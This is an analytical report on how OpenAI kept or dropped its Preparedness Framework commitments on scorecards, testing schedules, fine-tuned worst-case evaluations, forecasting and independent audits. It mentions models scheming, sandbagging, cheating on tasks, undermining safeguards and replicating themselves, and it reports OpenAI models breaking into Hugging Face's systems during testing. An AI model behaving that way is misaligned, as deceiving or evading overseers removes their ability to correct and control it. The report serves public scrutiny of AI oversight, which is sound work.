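OpenAI may have kept a better scorecard internally. In February 2025 it told governments that it evaluated each risk "through a dynamic Scorecard". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for a reporting scheme that the G7 countries set up, says that the company used scorecards at various stages of development and deployment. The May 2024 date on the GPT-4o scorecard also suggests that some internal record existed before that launch. OpenAI's statements are plausible, but none of this evidence shows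 how often anyone updated the ratings. If OpenAI promised only to maintain an internal scorecard, whether it kept that promise is unverifiable.

### What replaced the scorecard

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no scorecard, so the promise counts as dropped after 15 April 2025. OpenAI did not list the removal in its change log, and in the G7 report it published the same day, it still described classifying risks "in a scorecard". OpenAI may have continued the practice internally, or different people may have written the two documents.

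The change log does announce the end of the "low" and "medium" ratings. OpenAI explained that these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is largely true, since under the beta a model rated medium faced the same rules on release, development and security as one rated low. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2024 that the medium thresholds did not matter at all.

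But the public could see from the ratings how close OpenAI's models were to the high threshold. The number of categories rated medium rose from one for GPT-4o to two for o1, three for o3-mini and four for deep research. On the new scale, all seven releases would get the same rating, below high. Outsiders can still follow the trend through individual test scores, but those are harder to interpret, and OpenAI can change the tests from one model to the next.

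OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It was the only category OpenAI had rated medium in all seven releases. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its regulatory obligations, does include a related risk, "harmful manipulation".

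OpenAI had a better reason for removing the post-mitigation column. In the change log, it called it a "flawed approach" to repeat tests of dangerous abilities on a model with safety measures. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on such tests, but a user who gets around the refusals may get access to the full ability. Under version 2, OpenAI instead examines how well each safety measure works. This should be more informative if the company publishes what it finds.

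In version 2, OpenAI finally made an explicit promise to publish. It committed to releasing information about its preparedness results "for major deployments". The information is to cover:

- the scope of the testing;
- evaluations of the model's abilities in each tracked category;
- the reasoning behind the decision to deploy;
- any other facts about the model that were decisive;
- the safety measures, if the model is beyond a high threshold.

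This settles the old dispute in the public's favor. It also covers the reasoning behind a release, which OpenAI had not promised in the beta to publish. But the clause has no deadline, so a card published 87 days after a launch would comply. OpenAI may also redact or summarize the information to protect its intellectual property or for safety.

The most important limit on OpenAI's promise to publish is the word "major", which the company did not define. Its testing rules cover some agents that only its own staff use, but it is doubtful that an internal deployment would count as a major one. OpenAI could therefore test a powerful internal agent, follow every rule in version 2 and publish nothing about it.

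OpenAI met the new promise at the first opportunity. It launched o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, one day after adopting version 2, and published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* the same day. The card states that it is the first under the new framework. The SAG concluded that neither model reached the high threshold in any of the three categories OpenAI now tracked.

The release of GPT-4.1 shows how much could depend on the word "major". OpenAI released the model to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the company's most advanced. Version 2 came out a day later, so the new clause did not yet apply, but the same explanation would probably have exempted the model from it. Version 2 requires tests for "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, and for incremental updates only if their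 abilities increase unexpectedly. OpenAI decides which models belong in each group, and outsiders would need its unpublished test results to challenge that decision.

In May 2025 OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that looks more like a running scorecard. It compares several models side by side, and OpenAI said it would update the page periodically instead of reporting results only at launch. But the hub was designed for everyday safety problems: whether models produce harmful content, resist attempts to bypass their rules, make up facts, and follow instructions in the right order of priority. It launched without ratings for biological, chemical or cyber risks, or for AI self-improvement, so frequent updates to its existing tests would not restore the scorecard.

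## Repeated testing and the search for new risks

OpenAI's published ratings depend on when the company tested its models and how hard it tried to draw out their dangerous abilities. In the beta framework, it promised to test models throughout training, including versions trained for misuse. It also promised to look for risks outside its four categories and to forecast how risks would develop.

### Testing before, during and after training

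OpenAI promised to run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", for example when effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It also promised to test checkpoints periodically during training.

In the beta, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if its post-mitigation risk was critical. It needed these tests to apply that rule, because it had to know what an unfinished model could do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued more broadly in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developing a powerful model and using it inside the company can put the public at risk before the model is released. It recommended earlier testing and better forecasting instead of more testing just before release.

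Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference model. Suppose the last model OpenAI tested took 10 units of computation to train. The table shows three hypothetical successors.

| Model | Computation | Efficiency gain | Effective compute | Does the trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last model tested | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | |
| Successor A | 18 | 1.0 | 18 (1.8 times) | No |
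| Successor B | 15 | 1.6 | 24 (2.4 times) | Yes |
| Successor C | 8 | 3.0 | 24 (2.4 times) | Yes |

Successor B passes the trigger although neither its computation nor its efficiency doubled. It reaches the trigger after 12.5 of its 15 units of computation, so OpenAI would have to test a checkpoint about five-sixths of the way through training. Successor C passes the trigger with less computation than the old model. Successor A does not pass it, but OpenAI would still have to test the model if its abilities had changed noticeably. The result can depend on the efficiency gain, which is an estimate. If OpenAI estimated successor B's gain at 1.3 instead of 1.6, the total would be 19.5 and the trigger would not apply.

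GPT-4.5 is the release most likely to have passed the trigger while the beta was in force. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) called it "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and wrote that it scaled up pre-training, the first main stage of training, beyond GPT-4o. But OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train either model. In some of its system cards from early 2025, OpenAI mentions evaluations throughout training, but only in general terms. To check the promise, an outsider would need the date of each test and the model's effective compute at that point.

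OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are a harder case. In version 2, OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so a rule that counted only compute could miss a large jump in ability. The beta's clause on algorithmic breakthroughs allowed for this, and o1, the first reasoning model, was a strong candidate for it.

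The evidence about tests at the end of training is better. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint of its mid-2025 flagship model and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. This is a sensible compromise, but the final check leaves out tests that need people, such as trials with biologists or professional hackers.

### Reports of shortened testing

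The 2023 framework required tests good enough to catch any significant change in ability. Reports of hurried testing are therefore relevant, even though OpenAI never promised that a round of tests would last a minimum number of days.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the preparedness tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper, the company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

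Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times that it had become less thorough. Her April 2025 article, which the blogger Bernie Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, while people who tested GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months in.

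If that tester is right, a week could easily have been too short for a more capable model such as o3. But GPT-4 came out nine months before the beta framework, so OpenAI never promised six months of testing.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation works well for tests that a computer can run and grade overnight, but it helps little with tests in which experts spend weeks looking for unexpected abilities.

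OpenAI could have made the stronger defense that a company testing its checkpoints throughout training needs only a short check at the end, because it already knows roughly what the model can do. The replies the newspaper printed do not include this argument.

The newspaper also reported criticism of tests on checkpoints that OpenAI later updated. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one tested, and OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

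In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, his April 2025 review of version 2, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested a way to avoid rushed testing. He thought delaying a release was costly and usually unnecessary. If OpenAI was not going to delay, he preferred a safety buffer to finishing every test before launch. The company would estimate how much better a model might do with more effort, add that to its test results, and check whether the total was still below the danger threshold.

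OpenAI partly kept its promise of repeated testing during the beta period. It published test results for seven releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but not for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. There is no way to verify whether it tested at each doubling of effective compute.

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the requirement to test whenever effective compute doubled. It promised instead to select a checkpoint for testing "if justified by our forecasts and threat models", which leaves the decision to the company. The rise of reasoning models is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but less of a reason to delete the requirement, since the 2023 beta already required tests after other changes in ability.

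Testing time remained a problem after the rewrite. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that AI companies were giving them days instead of weeks to test models (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). That month, during safety testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argued that release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests.

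OpenAI moved partly in this direction in August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools during reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error. These rules should catch bad behavior earlier, but they do not replace a schedule for measuring what an unfinished model can do.

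### Fine-tuned worst-case models

Evaluators can remove a model's refusals by training a helpful-only version, which answers dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones. This version may still do badly at a dangerous task because it lacks specialist knowledge or practice. In the beta, OpenAI promised to also fine-tune models for particular kinds of misuse. For biology, this could mean training the model on specialized virology data before the test.

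Suppose a helpful-only model solves 30% of a set of laboratory problems, and a version fine-tuned on similar problems solves 70%. The lower score is a reasonable guide to what a customer could get by tricking the model out of its refusals, while the higher score is closer to what a skilled group could get if it obtained the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and trained it further. If the danger threshold were 50%, the rating would depend on which version was tested.

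Even the higher figure could be too low, since another group might have better data or build better software around the model. In version 2, OpenAI called the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Steven Adler, who according to Lawfare previously led dangerous capabilities testing for OpenAI, examined whether the company was doing these tests. In his 2025 post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he wrote that only OpenAI had promised them and called its vision "truly laudable", but he could not tell from its public reports whether it was following through. A commenter who had worked on early dangerous capability tests in 2022 recalled that everyone had expected the tests to eventually include fine-tuning, and was sad that this was still not the norm.

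The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done only limited testing with fine-tuning, using an older and less capable model. It also reported that OpenAI had never published how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identified one published result, a mention in the o3-mini card that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning. The card gave no such result for a newer model. OpenAI's cards also list custom training among its methods, but that could describe a helpful-only model. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI "ignored" the promise to fine-tune, which is slightly too harsh given the GPT-4o result.

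Adler told the newspaper that if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment, "the public deserves to know". OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was confident its methods were the best available. It also said its reports made those methods transparent. If the reports are transparent, their lack of fine-tuned results for o1 and later models is good evidence that OpenAI did not test fine-tuned versions of those models.

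People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that running them was expensive because it required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. OpenAI might have wanted to change the promise because of this expense.

OpenAI changed the wording in version 2, which mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what the company might do "if the weights will be released". In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

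Two months later, OpenAI answered "None" when the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had fine-tuned their current frontier model on dangerous tasks before releasing it. OpenAI said it had tested helpful-only models, and that it considered this appropriate for models that people use through its platform and whose weights it does not release. It also said its Preparedness Framework codified this approach.

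The answer almost certainly refers to o3, which OpenAI launched just after adopting version 2. But the Financial Times had reported on o3's testing several days earlier, while the beta still applied. OpenAI therefore did at least some of this testing while the beta called for fine-tuned versions, and later justified the omission under version 2, which no longer called for them.

The reason is fairly good for deciding whether to release a model. A customer who can use a model only through OpenAI's service cannot retrain it at will, so a test that assumes unlimited retraining would exaggerate what customers can do. However, OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models through that service. It can inspect their training data and block misuse, but a helpful-only test does not measure what customers could do if those checks failed. In version 2, OpenAI listed "enabling finetuning" among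 the changes that can make earlier test results outdated.

The reason is much weaker for deciding how well to guard a model against theft. Under the beta, the pre-mitigation rating was meant to guide OpenAI's security efforts. A thief could fine-tune the stolen weights without supervision, and a state or well-funded criminal group would have the motive and the money to do it. If OpenAI tests only helpful-only models, it could therefore protect a model less than it planned to under the beta.

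OpenAI did this kind of testing in 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. It fine-tuned the model to see whether a malicious user could raise it to the high threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the method and noted that the experiments covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, two of the three categories in version 2. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Study*, OpenAI announced that the model did not reach the high threshold even after this training. The exercise suggests that such tests were possible without an agreed method.

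During the beta period, OpenAI partly kept this promise for GPT-4o, judging by one biological task. The promise lapsed for o1 and later models. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it for models whose weights it does not release.

### The search for unknown unknowns

OpenAI admitted in the beta that its list of four categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to keep searching for other catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness team was to argue for adding any it found. The team would follow new research and watch for unexpected kinds of misuse.

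The sample scorecard has a row for "unknown unknowns", but none of the scorecards OpenAI has published does. Stein-Perlman, who thought the idea made no sense, wrote that OpenAI had ignored it. His objection is convincing when applied to the rating, because nobody can test a model for a risk that nobody has identified, and a "low" rating would mean only that the search had found nothing. But it does not apply to the search, which could produce a list of new risks to investigate.

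OpenAI published no account of a search for new risks while the 2023 beta framework was in force. The best evidence that it conducted one is version 2, which introduced five "Research Categories" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for full tracking.

| Research Category | What a model might do | Place in the beta |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Part of model autonomy |
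| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself and acquire resources | Part of model autonomy |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create such a threat | Part of CBRN |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | None |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | No category, though persuasion included tests for deception |

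Three of the five categories are parts of old ones that OpenAI moved to a lower level of scrutiny. The other two, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, are closer to what the search was supposed to find. Both matter because a model that hides its abilities can make every other test result misleading. But safety researchers outside OpenAI had discussed these dangers for years, so adding them doesn't show that OpenAI had a continual process for finding risks.

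The beta version of the framework did not require OpenAI to publish anything about its search for new risks. The company could have searched without outsiders knowing, so they cannot verify whether it kept this promise during the beta period.

The continual search for new risks counts as dropped from version 2, although some related work remains. OpenAI promised to review its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information" and to develop tests for the five risks it named as Research Categories. It also promised to publish summaries of its findings on those five risks "where feasible", which gives outsiders more to check than the old promise did. However, researching these risks is a different task from looking for new ones.

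### Forecasts and early warnings

Some safety measures take months to build, so OpenAI wanted to know about dangerous abilities before models developed them. In the beta it promised to study how these abilities grow with scale and to use the results in an internal "preparedness roadmap". If it forecast that a model would reach high risk, it also had to have stronger security in place by the time that happened.

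One of OpenAI's invented examples shows how this was supposed to work. The Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting a model and, as a result, now expects the cybersecurity risk to become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The team asks for an urgent review, and OpenAI halts work on the new model until it has adequate safety measures.

OpenAI published at least one forecast while the beta framework was in force, though it had not promised to publish any. In its February 2025 system card for deep research, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross the high threshold in the near future.

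In June 2025, after the rewrite, OpenAI repeated the warning more prominently. Heidecke said the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the high level, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI first used its safeguards for high biological risk in July, with ChatGPT Agent. The February warning had therefore given the public about five months' notice. OpenAI also had the safeguards ready when it needed them, which makes this the clearest case of forecasting working as the beta intended.

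During the beta period, OpenAI partly kept its promise to forecast risks. Its warning on biology was specific and proved useful. It published no comparable forecast for cybersecurity, persuasion or autonomy, and outsiders cannot tell whether the internal roadmap existed.

Stein-Perlman regretted that version 2 "hardly mentions forecasting capabilities" and thought the beta was better on this. OpenAI still refers to forecasts in version 2, for example in deciding whether to test a checkpoint, but no longer makes any team responsible for producing them.

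A later warning about cybersecurity came with much less notice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. On 1 September, 25 days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold.

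OpenAI deserves credit for telling the public quickly. But it was reporting test results for a model it had already built, whereas the team in its 2023 example had six months to prepare. OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning that update, despite evidence that Astra might already have reached that level.

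## Independent audits

OpenAI chooses the tests behind its ratings, runs them and reports the scores. It promised in the beta framework that independent auditors would check its scorecard results and safety measures, either by reproducing its findings or by reviewing its methodology. It also promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The two promises are easy to confuse because the same organizations could do both kinds of work, but OpenAI's records on them are very different.

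### How an audit differs from an outside test

Suppose OpenAI reports that a new model solved 20 of 100 hacking challenges, and rates its cybersecurity risk as low. An outside group tests the model on 40 challenges of its own, and the model solves 14, or 35%. The group can't tell from this whether OpenAI's 20% is correct, because its own challenges may be easier.

An auditor could rerun OpenAI's 100 challenges on the same version of the model, or read OpenAI's logs and grading rules. Suppose the logs show that the testing software crashed in 15 of the 80 attempts that OpenAI counted as failures. The correct score could then be anywhere from 20% to 35%, and OpenAI would have to reconsider the rating.

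An outside group that runs its own tests needs only the model, while an auditor also needs the original questions, the transcripts and the reasoning that led from the scores to the rating. But the outside group might discover a dangerous ability that OpenAI never looked for, which an auditor who checked only OpenAI's own tests would miss.

An auditor with the raw data could have settled Stein-Perlman's objection to GPT-4o's low biology rating by checking whether the rating followed from the results. Another outside biology test would only have added a second set of results, whose interpretation could also be disputed.

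### Who tested OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave outsiders substantial access while the beta framework was in force. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful or unexpected behavior. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 report for the G7 scheme that the red teamers together spoke 45 languages and used successive snapshots of the model for several months. In August 2024, it signed voluntary agreements on research and testing with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models.

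OpenAI gave the most detail about o3, in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's mid-2025 survey. It launched o3 one day after the beta ended, so almost all the testing before launch took place under the beta. The table combines the survey answers with what OpenAI told the G7 about o1. "Scheming" means a model secretly works toward goals its developers did not intend.

| Model | Outside group | What it tested | Nearest category in the beta |
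|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | METR | Autonomy and AI research tasks | Model autonomy |
| o1 | Apollo Research | Scheming | Persuasion, which included tests for deception |
| o3 | METR | General autonomy, and cheating on tasks to get a high score | Model autonomy |
| o3 | Apollo Research | Scheming and strategic deception | Persuasion |
| o3 | Pattern Labs, a security firm | Evading detection, simulated network attacks, exploiting software flaws | Cybersecurity |
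| o3 | US AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological abilities | Cybersecurity, CBRN |
| o3 | UK AI Security Institute (renamed in 2025) | Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities, and an early version of the safeguards | Cybersecurity, CBRN, model autonomy |

For o3, outside evaluators received early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. The deepest access OpenAI reported was to a helpful-only model or a base model, which has had no safety training. On the survey form, it did not tick the two deeper options, which were fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to the model's weights or internal activity. Evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still capped the number.

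Evaluators had little time. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access for any evaluator was "more than two weeks". The next option on the form was more than three weeks, so the longest access was probably between two and three weeks. Since this was a maximum, it is consistent with the Financial Times report that some people who tested o3 had less than a week.

Nondisclosure agreements covered results from before a model's release, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish them. After release, anyone could test the public version and publish without permission. OpenAI also put excerpts or summaries of evaluators' findings in its system cards. It showed evaluators its summaries beforehand but had "the final say" on what went into the cards.

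OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes how the company works with outsiders and includes excerpts from its contracts. The excerpts treat the output of unreleased models as confidential, and the definition covers individual "versions and snapshots". A group that tested an early checkpoint might therefore still need permission to publish its results after launch if the released model was a later version.

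OpenAI allows some publication under these rules. Its November account links to a report on o1 by Apollo Research that OpenAI had reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a milder one remains because a testing group needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access to the next model.

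OpenAI kept its promise of external access during the beta period. It had promised to "continue" giving researchers and governments access when it released models, and it did so for its most important ones. There is less evidence of government access in the months before August 2024. Two weeks is a short time to look for unfamiliar dangers, but OpenAI hadn't promised a minimum.

### Whether any of this was an audit

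OpenAI told the G7 that outside groups "add an additional layer of validation for key risks", which could support a defense that it kept its audit promise. The word "findings" in the audit clause could mean the rating itself, not the individual test scores. On that reading, if METR ran its own autonomy tasks on o1 and came to the same general conclusion as OpenAI, it would in a sense have reproduced a finding.

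The stated purpose of the audits was accurate reporting, but nothing in OpenAI's descriptions suggests that METR or anyone else compared the published results with the underlying data. Outside testers could agree with OpenAI about a model even if OpenAI had misreported its scores. In the November account, OpenAI called these evaluations "open-ended testing where outside teams apply their own methods" and said they supplement the ones it runs under the Preparedness Framework.

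OpenAI rated persuasion medium every time, based largely on how well a model could change people's minds. None of the outside tests in the table measured that, though Apollo Research's tests were relevant to deception.

The UK institute's work on o3 came closest to meeting the other half of the clause, which covers safety measures. But the institute examined an early version of the safeguards, and OpenAI did not say that the institute had verified any claim about them.

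No audit of OpenAI's scorecard results from the beta period has been published. OpenAI had not promised to publish one, so the lack of a report proves little by itself. But OpenAI also passed up several natural opportunities to mention an audit, which is stronger evidence that none took place. Its February 2025 update for governments did not mention audits. Two months later, in response to a question on the G7 form about whether it used independent outside expertise to assess risks, OpenAI referred readers to its answer about red teaming and outside testing.

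OpenAI had a third opportunity to report an audit in its November 2025 account, which looked back as far as GPT-4. The account listed methodology reviews, one of the two methods the audit clause had allowed, among three kinds of outside assessment. Its only example of such a review was for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost four months after replacing the beta framework.

OpenAI's contract excerpts make the outside group's work, and even the terms of the agreement, confidential. That could explain why an auditor said nothing, but not why OpenAI said nothing, since the company could have disclosed an audit at any time. One excerpt also ends most of the secrecy after two years, so anyone who had audited the GPT-4o scorecard on those terms in the summer of 2024 would now be free to say so.

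### Two defenses

OpenAI could argue that it meant audits only for dangerous models. In both of the beta's invented examples, the audit happens when a model has reached, or is about to reach, high or critical risk. OpenAI rated every model in the period medium or below even without safety measures, so on this reading no audit was required.

This reasonably describes when an audit matters most, but the clause covers "Scorecard evaluations" without setting a minimum level of risk. The argument also depends on the ratings being right. Under this reading, a company that wrongly rated a dangerous model as medium would have no reason to call for an audit, even though an audit should catch that mistake.

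The second defense is that there were hardly any auditors to hire. OpenAI had anticipated this problem in the examples in its beta framework. The concern was fair in December 2023, when outsiders had little experience testing a company's models and even less experience checking the company's own tests.

The defense weakened over time. By December 2024, METR and Apollo Research had tested o1, and OpenAI trusted their work enough to include it in the system card. A group that can design a good autonomy test can also read OpenAI's and point out its flaws. Such a group might not have been able to reproduce the results, since OpenAI later explained that some experiments need infrastructure and skills that are rare outside the major laboratories. But the audit clause already allowed a review of methodology instead.

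Standards were slow to develop. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, still gave advice on how to design valid outside tests. Immature standards would have excused an imperfect audit, and the auditor could have listed the limits of its work. But they are a poor excuse for holding no audits in 16 months, particularly as OpenAI has not said that it looked for auditors and failed to find any.

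The audit promise therefore lapsed during the beta period, even though a secret audit remains possible.

### What replaced the audit clause

In version 2, OpenAI replaced the audit clause with three provisions on outside participation.

| Provision | What the outsiders examine | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | The model's dangerous abilities | "If we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and "when available and feasible" |
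| Third-party stress testing | The safety measures | If OpenAI decides that the deployment warrants it, and "if high quality third-party testing is available" |
| Independent expert opinion | The evidence that goes to the SAG | The SAG "may opt" to get it |

The first two provisions concern external testing. OpenAI says it "will" work with third parties, but only if it decides that a deployment calls for them and that suitable groups are available. It could release a new model without any outside evaluation and still comply if it had judged deeper testing unnecessary.

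OpenAI may base that judgment partly on its Capabilities Report, the internal document that compiles its own test results. If a flawed biology test made a dangerous model look harmless, OpenAI would see little reason for deeper testing, so the people most likely to notice the flaw would not examine the model.

The third provision is the closest to an audit, because the experts review OpenAI's evidence instead of producing their own, but it is entirely optional. OpenAI notes that the experts may specialize in a field such as biology and not be experts in AI. Such experts could judge whether a laboratory task was realistic but might not notice that the testers had set up the model badly. Their opinions go to the SAG, and OpenAI did not promise to publish them.

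OpenAI still produces the results that auditors were supposed to check. In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI described Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'", so it could have kept the audit promise by replacing the old name with the new one. Because none of the three provisions commits OpenAI to an independent check of its reported results, the audit promise counts as dropped from 15 April 2025.

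OpenAI no longer promises access to outside testers unconditionally, but its framework still provides for outside testing under certain conditions, and that testing has continued. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, and it let several groups read the model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research lists an assessment of GPT-6 Astra from September 2026.

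### The review of gpt-oss

The outside review of gpt-oss in 2025 was much closer to the audit OpenAI had promised in 2023. Repeating OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of the model would have been very expensive, so the company asked outside assessors, including METR, to review its methods and results.

The process took several weeks. OpenAI shared details of its training method and records of the model's attempts at the test tasks. The assessors responded with recommendations, some of which led OpenAI to change the final version of the experiment. OpenAI also published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

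This broadly fits the second method in the audit clause, "reviewing methodology to ensure soundness". But the assessors were helping to improve an experiment still in progress, whereas an auditor would normally judge finished work. Their help probably made the experiment better, and the published list let readers see where OpenAI and its critics disagreed.

The review came too late to count toward the beta period, and OpenAI was no longer obliged to arrange it. But it weakens the claim that nobody could do such work. METR had been testing OpenAI's models during the beta period, and there is no obvious reason it could not have reviewed OpenAI's methods then.

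For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked a panel of biologists and other specialists to work through their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores to challenge its own conclusions about novices. But this was a new test, and the experts did not check the results of the existing ones.

### Embedded assessments

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that outside groups had often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. It called for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

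Anthropic said it would set up a program of this kind, and on 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities for the work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the first priority was an independent assessment of the company's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence held up and whether its teams had followed their own conditions.

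This is recognizably auditing, and in some ways it is broader than the 2023 promise, which did not cover the conduct of OpenAI's teams. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, drawing on the practice of independent auditors in other high-stakes industries.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organizations.

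| Assessor | Task | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
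| Transluce | Review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

METR had already tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, and it published a review in October 2026 that identified gaps.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the task that most resembles the old audit clause, because it will examine OpenAI's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

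- **Access.** Its staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They may also read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
- **Conflicts.** Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
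- **Disputes.** A disagreement goes first to a contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the executives and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.
- **Publication.** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee receives the complete version.

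OpenAI's general protocols for the program also provide for disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods, and time to deal with findings before publication.

Transluce's freedom to write its own report is a clear improvement on the system cards, where OpenAI had the final say. The rule on internal models is a serious restriction, because the public would learn nothing from Transluce about a danger like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before release, if the model involved was never released. The board committee would be told, so the value of this part of the arrangement depends on what the committee does with the information.

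If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms at length.

Several researchers objected that this was not what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow access, that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees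 not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the September promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion but was glad that credible groups were doing the assessments and asking worthwhile questions. He was less sure about Goodfire, whose role looked to him like contract work for OpenAI. The description of that role supports his view, since Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

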